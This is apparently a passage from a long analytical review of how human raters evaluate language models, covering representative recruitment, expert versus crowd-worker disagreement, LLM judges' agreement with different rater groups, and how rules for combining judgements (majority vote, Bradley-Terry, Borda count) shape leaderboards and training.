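A rough calculation suggests that chance could change the rankings considerably. With about 2,200 comparisons in a group, each of the 28 models appears about 160 times, so its win rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. If the models' true win rates were evenly spaced from 30% to 70%, neighbours would be only 1.5 points apart, and a standard error of four points would move a typical model by roughly two places. Partial pooling should make the chance shifts in HUMAINE smaller, but it is unclear by how much.

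Two observations suggest that the effect of age is at least partly real. The groups on all three dimensions were of similar size, so chance alone should not have produced shifts about twice as large for age as for ethnicity. Magistral Medium also did worse with older raters in both countries, though the researchers picked it from 28 models because it illustrated the pattern well. However, partial pooling may exaggerate the contrast between age and the other two dimensions. It shrinks groups' adjustments more where the groups seem to differ little, which removes chance differences along with real ones, so the figures for ethnicity and politics may contain less noise than the figure for age.

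Anyone with the data could settle the question by repeatedly shuffling the age labels among the participants and recomputing the rankings. Age would explain little if random labels typically produced shifts of 2.5 places, but most of the reported effect would be real if the shifts were typically one place.

Even a real shift in rank can reflect a tiny difference in preference. The leading models in the Arena ranking cited earlier were so close that moving 2.8 places would typically change a model's chance of winning an even contest by less than one percentage point. Differences in win rates between age groups, reported with margins of error, would be more informative than differences in rank.

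The hierarchical model also assumes that the effects of different characteristics add together, so that being over 55 shifts a person's preferences by the same amount whatever their politics. This may be wrong. Petrova and colleagues checked a related assumption using the rate of ties, and found that particular combinations of characteristics explained between 7% and 50% of the variation between groups. Some of this is probably noise, since the smallest combination, Black supporters of Reform UK, had only 26 observations. The researchers chose the simpler model because dividing people by all three characteristics left nearly half the combinations with fewer than 100 observations.

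HUMAINE also does not show how much bias representative recruitment corrects, because it reports neither the ranking without population weights nor a ranking of the same models by a self-selected pool at the same time. All the participants had signed up for paid online studies, and weighting by age, ethnicity and politics cannot make them typical in other respects. Petrova and colleagues suggest adding gender, education and socioeconomic status, and extending the study beyond two Western countries.

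### Raters can choose only among the answers shown

A perfectly representative pool of raters can still give misleading results if the answers they compare are too alike. Suppose a user writes about struggling with a loss, and 45% of the public would want a reply that draws on religious faith. If both models give secular replies, those people will have to choose by length or tone. Their votes will enter the ranking or training data as a preference for longer or warmer secular replies.

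In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta, tested how common this problem is. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race.

Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60, with four possible responses to each. The researchers had prepared three of the responses, two expressing opposite values and one balanced between them. The fourth was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama 3.3. Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts that political scientists have found to divide people around the world. One is between traditional and religious values and secular and rational ones. The other is between economic and physical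 security, which the researchers call "survival" values, and individual self-expression.

The researchers scored a secular choice 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0, then averaged each person's scores. They did the same for self-expression and survival. People's averages varied widely in every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to score the answers on the same two scales. In English, all 21 models scored almost entirely as secular and self-expressive.

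Only 41% of people scored in the same region as the models, meaning at or above the lowest model score on both scales.

The other 59% do not necessarily dislike what the models write. Someone who always picked the balanced response would score 0.5 on both scales and could fall outside the region while finding the models' answers acceptable. The main analysis also left out every choice of the ordinary Llama response, and those choices are the best direct evidence of whether people like what a model writes by default. Each person's score on one scale is based on only about seven prompts, so some of the spread between people is noise. The finding that the models cluster much more tightly than people do is more reliable than the exact percentage.

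The clustering limits what developers can learn from raters. Developers usually produce the candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times, using a setting called temperature to make its word choice more random. This did not reliably vary the values the answers expressed. When the researchers generated sets of four answers this way, only 15% of the sets included at least one traditional answer, and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values.

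When the researchers asked one model to write all four answers together and told it to make them "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. As noted earlier, the same principle applies to raters, whose average improves most when their errors run in opposite directions.

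To test whether this variety mattered for training, the researchers used prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset whose creators recruited 1,500 raters with attention to diversity. They prepared three sets of candidate answers. The first came from a single model in the usual way, the second was PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third came from a single model told to vary its answers. In each run, GPT-4o picked the answer closest to one chosen value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained Llama models on those picks. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained model expressed that value more than the original model did.

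Models fine-tuned on the first two sets of candidates beat the originals on the chosen value only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied answers won around 70–90% of comparisons. One model told to vary its answers was therefore more useful than 21 models that answered independently. Recruiting varied raters, as PRISM did, could not have made up for the lack of variety in the answers, because a rater with traditional values seldom had a traditional answer to choose.

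The experiment shows what training data must contain before a model can learn a preference from it. It does not show that people would be happier with the result, since a program made all the choices and each run trained the model toward a single value. Real raters would have conflicting preferences, and the developer would still have to decide how to combine them.

Meta's public dataset, Community Alignment, uses the new method. It contains 233,319 comparisons, about two thirds of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. These raters came from a data-labelling platform and are separate from the 15,000 people in the survey. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

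Deliberately varied answers suit training better than a leaderboard. An arena is meant to compare the answers that models normally give, so instructing them to give unusual ones would defeat its purpose. But its ranking shows only which of the available models people like best. If every model lacks something that many people want, voters can only mark both answers as bad, and they can't say why.

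### Who should choose the target population

Representative recruitment reduces sampling bias only relative to a specified population. In the earlier example, models A and B were tied among all adults, 40% of whom were young. If young people made up 60% of chatbot users, A would lead among users with 55%. If young people sent 80% of all messages, weighting by messages instead of people would give A 60%, the same figure as the unweighted pool. The pool's result would then be unbiased as a measure weighted by messages, even though it is 10 points too high as an estimate of all adults' preferences.

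Weighting a sample to match the wrong population can be worse than not weighting it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) analyses a survey of people who use AI assistants, who tend to be younger and better educated than other adults. It argues that weighting the sample to match the whole adult population would make it look more like non-users and add bias. *Weight a Minute* (2025) found that, in medical data, weighting a trial's results to an unsuitable population sometimes produced more error than leaving them unweighted.

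Statistics cannot determine which population raters should represent, because that depends on what the ranking is for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) advises people who collect subjective labels to decide first whom the labels should represent, and then to ask whether they can realistically recruit such people. A company that wants to improve its product has good reason to sample its customers. A government that wants to know whether chatbots serve its citizens should also include people who do not use them, since some may avoid chatbots because current models suit them badly. A ranking based only on current users would miss these people's complaints, and developers who followed it would have little reason to win them over.

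Including non-users also has a drawback, because many of them have had little practice with chatbots and their first impressions may be a poor guide to what they would want after a month of use. For questions of harm, the relevant population may be the people affected by the outputs, rather than users or the general public. A hospital's patients may never use the assistant that summarises their records, but they have more at stake in its errors than the doctors who do.

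The people who will act on a ranking are usually best placed to choose its target population, and they should choose it before seeing the results. Otherwise a developer could try several defensible populations and publish the one in which its model wins. If an arena doesn't choose a population, its visitors become the population by default. They are a reasonable population for a site that serves enthusiasts, but a poor one for a leaderboard that companies and governments consult when they buy software for everyone else.

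Readers of a public leaderboard have different purposes, so no single target population will suit them all. Its operators can publish results by group, with the number of raters and the margin of error for each, and let readers apply their own weights. A charity that wants an assistant for pensioners could then look at the votes of people over 55. It would still need to check how those people were recruited, since pensioners who take paid surveys online may be more comfortable with a chatbot than those it hopes to help.

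## Experts and crowd workers judging the same answers

Expertise matters when an answer can contain errors that an ordinary reader would miss. Few hospital patients, for example, could tell whether a summary of their records gives the right dose of a drug. If laypeople instead judge accuracy by how assertive an answer sounds, as the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment seemed to, a larger lay panel will repeat the mistake.

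Expertise matters less when an evaluation is meant to measure laypeople's own reactions, such as whether a reply feels kind to the person receiving it. A haematologist can tell whether an explanation of a blood test is correct, but may be a poor judge of whether a patient could follow it, because the haematologist already knows the terms. Asking which answer is better overall mixes both kinds of judgement, so a disagreement between experts and crowd workers doesn't by itself show who is right.

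### One dataset, two pools

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested how much the choice between experts and crowd workers affects an evaluation. Most of the data came from MultiPref, which Zhang and colleagues had used to study why raters disagree. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons of answers from six language models, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), "expert" here means only a person with a graduate degree in the relevant subject, and the dataset's creators recruited both groups through the same platform, Prolific.

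The creators had assumed that raters within a group do not vary. Jha found that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, leaving about half the data without an expert majority. The main analysis therefore used only the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items, counting "tie" as a verdict, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Yet the six models ranked in the same order under both groups' labels.

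Jha also tried four rules for settling split votes on the full dataset. The share of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, but only one rule, which Jha calls hypothetical, changed the ranking.

The pattern was similar on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn test questions. Jha compared the verdicts of the benchmark's creators with those of the experts they had recruited, on 246 items where neither group was split. The groups differed on 30.5% of the items and chose opposite winners on 8.5% (21 items). Their rankings of six models were again identical. The recruited experts were mostly graduate students, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), so this comparison did not involve an ordinary crowd.

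These figures do not show that experts and crowd workers want different things, because two pairs of people from the same population would also disagree sometimes. Suppose 80% of all people, expert or not, prefer answer A to answer B. Two people both choose A with probability 0.64 and both choose B with probability 0.04. If two such pairs are each unanimous, the chance that they name opposite winners is

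2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04)² = 11%

This is not an estimate for MultiPref, because real items vary in how evenly they divide people, but it shows that chance could produce a figure like 9.2% even if the groups did not differ. A better test is whether an expert disagrees with a crowd worker more often than with another expert. Jha does not report this comparison for MultiPref.

In the original MT-Bench paper, two recruited experts agreed on 81% of first-turn judgments, excluding ties, and a recruited expert and one of the benchmark's creators agreed on 83%. On the second turn, the figures were 82% and 86%. Recruited experts therefore disagreed with the creators no more than with each other, so the two groups' differences on individual MT-Bench items look like ordinary variation between people.

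### How disagreements cancel in a ranking

A ranking depends on each model's total wins, so reversals in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model wins 500 of 1,000 comparisons under the experts' labels, and the crowd workers' labels reverse 92 of the results. If the reversals are unrelated to the model, about 46 losses become wins and about 46 wins become losses, so its win rate stays near 50%. Even 50 gains and 42 losses would raise its win rate by only 0.8 percentage points. But if crowd workers liked this model's long answers and 70 of the 92 reversals turned losses into wins, its win rate would rise by 4.8 points.

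In MultiPref, the models' ranking stayed the same when crowd workers replaced experts, because no model happened to gain enough on the one above it to close the gap between them. The switch changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points.

The shifts in win rate are better evidence of a difference between the groups than the reversals on individual items. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so random disagreement at the rates Jha observed would typically move its win rate by about one point. The observed shifts are nearly twice that, which suggests that experts and crowd workers differed slightly in which models they favoured. Some of the excess could still come from individual raters' habits, since about 200 raters supplied more than 40,000 judgements.

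Even if errors cancel out across many items, that does not help anyone who needs the right label for a particular item. Jha conjectures that reward models have this problem because they learn from individual comparisons. However, they learn from thousands of them, so random reversals may partly cancel there too. A consistent preference in one group would not cancel, and the model would learn it.

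### From six models to ten

Identical rankings of six models are weak evidence that the choice of raters rarely matters, because larger leaderboards have smaller gaps. To estimate how much this matters, Jha treated the difference between two models' shifts as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two neighbours then swap with probability

1 − Φ(gap / 2.6)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the pair that was 0.8 points apart, this is 38%. For a pair 4.3 points apart, it is 5%.

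Jha then imagined larger leaderboards whose models were evenly spaced over the same range of about 20 points. The middle column below shows the formula's result for each gap.

| Models | Gap between neighbours (points) | Chance that a given pair of neighbours swaps | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 34% | 0.9997 |

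Ten models ranked in order form nine neighbouring pairs, and each pair has about a 0.8 chance of keeping its order. The chance that no pair swaps is therefore about 0.8⁹, or 0.14 using the unrounded per-pair probability, and the chance of at least one swap is about 0.86.

The extrapolation assumes that new models would shift as much as these six did, that the shifts are independent and roughly normal, and that the models are evenly spaced. Assuming even spacing makes the estimates too low, because real leaderboards bunch models closely together, which makes swaps more likely. Assuming independence can make the estimates too high, because two versions of one model may share a style and shift together, which would make them less likely to swap. Part of the measured shift is noise, which also pushes the estimates up and would shrink with more votes per model.

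Jha finds a second method reassuring. Resampling the MultiPref items and recomputing both rankings moved at least one model 28% of the time, almost exactly the 0.28 in the table. This agreement is probably a coincidence, because the table assumes gaps of 4 points and the real gaps were uneven. One real pair had a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance that at least one pair swaps must be at least 38%. With the real gaps, the same formula gives about 60%. The resampling also measured a different kind of variation, since it varied the items but kept the same raters.

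The exact probabilities are therefore uncertain, but a fixed shift still matters more when models are closer together. As with the age groups in HUMAINE, though, a change of rank between such close models can reflect a tiny difference in preference.

### Which people an LLM judge agrees with

Developers often justify using an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Jha used a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons to check whether that rate depends on which people the judge is compared with. Jha showed each judge every pair in both orders, and the table includes only items where the order did not change the judge's verdict.

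| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 |

On the items where order didn't matter, all three judges were closer to the crowd workers than to the experts, and each difference was statistically significant. When the other items were included, the differences shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three were no longer clearly above zero. An earlier run of the second judge on half as many items was also inconclusive.

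The cause is unknown. Jha first attributed the difference to noisy labels. If that were right, the most consistent judge should have shown the largest difference, but it showed the smallest. Another possibility is that the judges' developers trained them on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha could not test this without knowing what the training data contained.

A developer could truthfully report that the first judge agrees with people 54% or 47% of the time, depending on which people the developer hired. GPT-4's results on MT-Bench varied by a similar amount. Excluding ties, it agreed with the benchmark's creators on 92% of first-turn votes and with the recruited experts on 85%. Anyone who claims that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore needs to specify which humans and describe the test. When Jha changed only a judge's answer format, the judge gave the same verdict as before on only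 47.2% of 500 items.

The gap was wider in a study with registered dietitians and clinical psychologists. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten experts and ten laypeople per field to choose between two answers to each of 25 requests in that field. GPT-4 agreed with laypeople 80% of the time in both fields, with dietitians 64% of the time and with psychologists 60%. Dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and psychologists 72%. With only 25 requests per field, the gaps between laypeople and experts amount to four or five requests, so their size is uncertain.

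The experts' explanations identified problems that the GPT-4 judge missed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 tended to repeat details from the answers and rate more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the psychologists worried that too much information could confuse or alarm a client. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by only four points.

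LLM judges can be closer to experts when the question is specific. In *What Users Cannot See*, two LLM judges used a detailed rubric to mark whether replies to distressed people endorsed those people's accounts of who was to blame. The judges' agreement with the average of two clinically trained raters was 0.63 and 0.65 (weighted kappa), compared with 0.41 for the average of about three laypeople. *CQA-Eval* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given the same instructions as medical experts, agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other on correctness and relevance, but less well on whether an answer communicated risks. These results may differ from Jha's because these judges had definitions to apply, while Jha's had to say which answer was better, but the studies also differ in many other ways.

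*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a method for evaluators who can afford only one expert. The expert labels part of the data, the evaluator checks whether the LLM judge or a non-expert comes closer to those labels, and the closer of the two can then label the rest.

### Whether more lay raters close the gap

Adding lay raters helps if laypeople are more often right than wrong. *But it sounded confident* describes a study in which 115 people judged medical advice from a chatbot. In each scenario, between 62% and 87% of them recognised accurate advice as accurate. When the advice about chest pain was inaccurate, 42% rejected it, 27% accepted it and the rest were neutral. When the advice about a rash was inaccurate, 58% rejected it and 22% accepted it. A single layperson would often have been wrong about the inaccurate advice, but a large panel would have rejected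 it in both cases.

Adding lay raters cannot help if they rate good and bad answers alike. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians sort AI-written answers to medical questions by accuracy. Laypeople said they were likely to follow the low-accuracy answers, and rated them about as valid and trustworthy as answers from doctors.

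Newer models write better answers, but lay ratings can still fail to distinguish between them. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to 30 medical questions. The physicians' scores differed clearly between models, with ChatGPT best on accuracy, completeness and advice about urgency. The laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference between them. However, the two groups rated different qualities, and models that differ in accuracy can be equally easy to understand. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated trustworthiness, usefulness and ease of understanding.

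*Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening* describes a smaller Italian study in which ten people judged ChatGPT's answers about bowel cancer screening trustworthy in every case. Experts' average accuracy scores ranged from 3.7 to 4.3 across scenarios. When nearly every rating is at the top of the scale, extra raters add almost no information.

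The emotional-support study is harder to interpret. A majority of lay raters noticed a kind of endorsement in only 18 of the 30 cases (60%) where both trained raters agreed it was present. They rarely reported endorsement where both trained raters saw none. If each lay rater independently had a 57% chance of noticing any given case, a majority of three would find 60% of them. By the earlier majority-vote calculation, a panel of 101 would then find about 91%. But if most people miss the same twelve cases, a panel of 101 would do no better than a panel of three. About three lay ratings per reply are too few to tell which is the case.

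Helpfulness ratings would not have revealed the problem either. The model endorsed people's accounts more often when told to act as a friend than when told to act as a therapist, but laypeople rated its replies almost equally helpful on average (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4, respectively).

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared expert and crowd ratings of 200 text conversations in which one side described a problem and the other offered support. Across 21 rating questions, the median agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between experts and the crowd. Experts also agreed with each other more than with the average crowd rating. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and adding more crowd workers would not remove this shared tendency. The averages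 included few people, though, with a median of three crowd ratings per conversation in one of the four datasets and one in another.

The experts and crowd workers sometimes disagreed on basic points. When a supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different," the experts called it dismissive. One of four crowd workers agreed, but the other three saw it as validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more or showing understanding.

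The clearest disagreement between experts and crowds is about writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers who had Master of Fine Arts training with 516 college-educated general readers. When the AI worked from instructions and examples in its prompt, the trained readers showed a roughly eightfold preference for the quality of the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI's writing (odds ratio 1.82, 95% confidence interval 1.53 to 2.15). That interval is so far from the experts' result that adding thousands more general readers would almost certainly have confirmed the disagreement.

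The gap between experts and general readers also depends on the texts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that after developers trained the AI on an author's books, both groups preferred its writing, and the gap between them on writing quality fell from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points. The trained AI no longer made the stylistic mistakes, such as clichés, that the researchers think the experts had been noticing.

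Expertise may have little effect on which answer a rater prefers when one is much better. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared answers from physicians and a chatbot to 70 questions about medicines. All three preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time, but they differed widely on how often the chatbot was wrong. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of its answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%.

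### Experts as an imperfect standard

Treating experts' verdicts as correct is risky because experts can disagree as much as crowd workers do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. They used the same calibrated rubric, but their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong label could do the most damage.

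The three psychiatrists disagreed at least partly because they had different clinical philosophies, which emerged in interviews. One put immediate safety first, another tried to keep the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. Some of their average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a compromise that may match nobody's idea of good care, and that a larger panel would not solve this. But a larger panel could show how common each philosophy is, which three psychiatrists cannot, and whether their differences are typical of the profession or particular to them.

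Averaging ratings from several experts reduces noise. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated transcripts of AI counselling. On four of five scales, reliability was only 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert but an estimated 0.79 to 0.84 for the panel average. The fifth scale stayed unreliable, at 0.30, partly because the simulated clients gave the experts little to judge.

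Under the earlier error formula, 19 experts who varied as much as the raters in that example but had no shared bias would give a more accurate average than any number of crowd workers with a shared bias of 0.3 points. Three such experts would be less accurate than 100 of those crowd workers. Hiring a few experts therefore improves accuracy only if the crowd's bias is large or the experts are unusually consistent.

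Experts can also agree less than laypeople do with the people who received the support. One dataset used by Kumar and colleagues included ratings from these recipients. On six questions about how the reply made them feel, their median agreement with crowd workers was 0.33, compared with 0.11 with experts. Kumar and colleagues caution that recipients and crowd workers may both give generous ratings out of politeness, which would inflate their agreement. Still, a recipient's own answer is better evidence of whether they felt understood than a communication scholar's answer.

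Ratings in the study by Afolabi and colleagues suggest a similar conflict. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. Using only the physicians' scores would reward answers that patients struggle to use, while using only the lay scores could reward answers that are clear but wrong. An evaluator can detect both problems by asking physicians whether the advice is safe and patients whether they understand it.

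## How the rule for combining judgements shapes the result

An evaluator can recruit a representative pool of raters and then lose much of the information in their judgements when combining them. In the earlier case, 60 of 100 people slightly prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 40 find A insulting. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 7, the 60 give A a 6, the 40 give it a 1, and everyone gives B a 5. The table shows the results of combining these scores under five different rules.

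| Rule | What it records | Which answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A win for A | A |
| Averaging | 4.0 for A, 5.0 for B | B |
| Keeping every judgement | 60 choices of A, 40 of B | A, by 60 to 40 |
| Predicting the full distribution | For A, 60% 6s and 40% 1s; for B, all 5s | Neither, until someone adds a rule |
| Choosing a panel | The choices of the selected raters | A, if most panel members come from the 60 |

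Unlike a majority vote, averaging reflects how strongly the 40 object. But A's average of 4.0 looks like the score of a mediocre answer, even though nobody gave it a 4. Averaging also gives more influence to people who use the ends of the scale.

Keeping every judgement preserves the split in the training data, but training can still nearly erase it from the language model's answers, just as it can amplify a slight preference for flattery. Suppose a reward model learns the 60–40 preference exactly, and the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer. After strong training (β = 10 in the earlier formula), the language model gives A, the majority's choice, 98% of the time.

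The rule does not always matter this much. When Jha settled split votes in four ways, only one of them changed the ranking of six models. The rule matters more when the same people keep disagreeing with the majority in the same direction.

### How the majority's favourite can come second

Suppose 60% of raters rank three models A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. In pairwise votes, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C unanimously. Pairwise majority voting therefore puts A first, but the Bradley-Terry model puts B first if each pair gets the same number of votes.

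This happens because the best-fitting scores make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. With 100 votes per pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120, B wins 40 + 100 = 140 and C wins 40 + 0 = 40. When all the models meet each other equally often, a model with more wins gets a higher score. The fitted scores put B about 53 points ahead of A on the leaderboard scale, which implies that B beats A 58% of the time, although B won only 40% of the actual votes between them.

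The Borda count, a voting rule, gives the same order. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. A hundred raters would give A 120 points, B 140 and C 40.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved in general that when people's choices depend on information the scoring model lacks, such as who is choosing, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the alternatives by Borda count. This applies to reward models as well as leaderboards, since both use the same formula. The proof assumes unlimited data, and a real reward model is a neural network that cannot score every possible answer independently, so it may follow the rule only approximately.

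The proof also assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up. In the example, A would come first if raters compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either with C. Chatbot Arena chose its pairs unevenly, favouring those that would most reduce uncertainty. But its published method gives more weight to votes on pairs that were unlikely to come up, as Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues explain in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026). This corrects for the uneven choice of pairs, so the Borda result should apply to a ranking fitted this way.

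There are reasonable arguments for both A and B. Sixty percent of people rank A first, and B leads only because C is on the list; without C, A would lead by 60 to 40. The laboratory that makes B could therefore overtake A by entering an inferior version of its own model. In B's favour, nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank A last.

How strongly people feel could settle the matter, but rankings do not show this. Here are two sets of scores that would produce exactly the same votes:

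| | The 60% score A, B, C | The 40% score A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 7, 6, 1 | 1, 7, 6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Second case | 7, 2, 1 | 5, 7, 6 | 6.2 | 4.0 |

B has a clearly higher average score in the first case, and A does in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the averages from pairwise choices, even with unlimited data. The Bradley-Terry order does match the order of the averages when the hidden variation is similar for every alternative, as with ordinary noise. Bradley-Terry scores therefore summarize a pool of noisy raters better than a pool of raters with different preferences.

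The researchers illustrate the problem with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. An assistant trained on their choices learns to leave the grant out, which slightly improves its answers for most users but seriously harms students who need the money. Giving strong preferences more weight would help these students, but the researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

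B's first place would be an error if the leaderboard is meant to show which model most people prefer, but I would not call it one if the aim is to find a broadly acceptable model. B's implied 58% win rate over A is wrong for either purpose.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to vote insincerely. If more than 20 of A's 60 supporters voted for C over B, against their real preference, A would come first. Voting this way is hard in an arena that hides the models' names, but a paid rater who wants the trained model to favour one political side can recognise that side's views in the answers.

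### Factions that a leaderboard hides

More votes may not reveal a faction if nobody records which votes came from the same person. Haghtalab and colleagues describe two populations choosing among six models, A to F. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from A to F and 40% rank them from F to A. The second has ten equal groups with different rankings. Every pairwise result is the same in both populations, so both produce a leaderboard that ranks the models from A to F.

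Suppose people try only the top three models. In the first population, these are the three models that 40% of people like least. In the second, each person's favourite is among them. Linking each person's votes would distinguish the two populations, because everyone who prefers F to A also prefers E to B in the first, but nobody does in the second.

The researchers test for local stability, a criterion from earlier work on committee elections. A list of the top *k* models fails if more than 1/*k* of users prefer some model outside the list to everything on it. The first population's top three fails because 40% of users prefer F to all three models, which is above the 33% limit.

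The researchers tested whether this could happen on a real leaderboard with a simulation built from Arena data on 20 leading models. They treated each of the 20 largest categories of prompt as a group of users with its own typical ranking, and varied how closely individuals followed it. When individuals stayed close to their group's ranking, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five failed the test. With somewhat more individual variation, only the top five failed, and with a great deal more, every list passed. Two alternative methods, which add models that serve poorly represented users, passed at every level of variation.

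The groups in this simulation represent kinds of task, not kinds of people, so the simulation is not evidence that real voters form factions this large. The alternative methods must choose which models each user compares next, so they cannot run on votes already collected. Longer lists need more votes from each user, and most arena users cast only a few. One of the methods has a mathematical guarantee, but that guarantee allows about 64 times the 1/*k* limit, so it places no restriction on a top ten.

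### What happens when a model learns from split ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how the rule for combining judgements affects a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five answers to gender-related prompts and rated each answer for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotyping and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a small model without safety training, so some were offensive. An average of 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 items, and they were not unanimous on about 85% of items.

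The table shows the statistically significant differences between groups, after adjustment for other characteristics and for the habits of individual raters.

| Group and comparison group | Quality | Difference in the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | −18% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotyping | −21% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% |
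| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | +28% |
| Black raters, compared with White raters | Emotional awareness | +44% |
| Black raters, compared with White raters | Sensitivity | +58% |
| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% |

These are changes in odds, and the corresponding changes in probability are smaller. Odds 18% lower turn a 50% chance into 45%, and odds 44% higher turn it into 59%. All seven differences have p-values of 0.01 or less. Chance alone would typically produce no more than one such result in 70 comparisons, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. People within each group also disagreed a great deal, with alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

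The researchers then trained seven small open models on different groups' ratings, using the same number from each group. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness. Averaged over the seven models, training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Emotional-awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White raters' ratings than on Black raters'.

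Conservative and Black raters rated emotional awareness more generously, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. Generous raters may identify fewer answers as lacking, which gives a model less to learn from. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini's standards may be closer to those of liberal and White raters. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

The rule for handling disagreement had a much larger effect than the choice of group. All the models in the next table learned from five-point toxicity ratings by the same people. The table shows changes relative to the untrained models, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

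| Rule | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did (0.242 / 0.158 = 1.53). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information, which majority voting suppresses.

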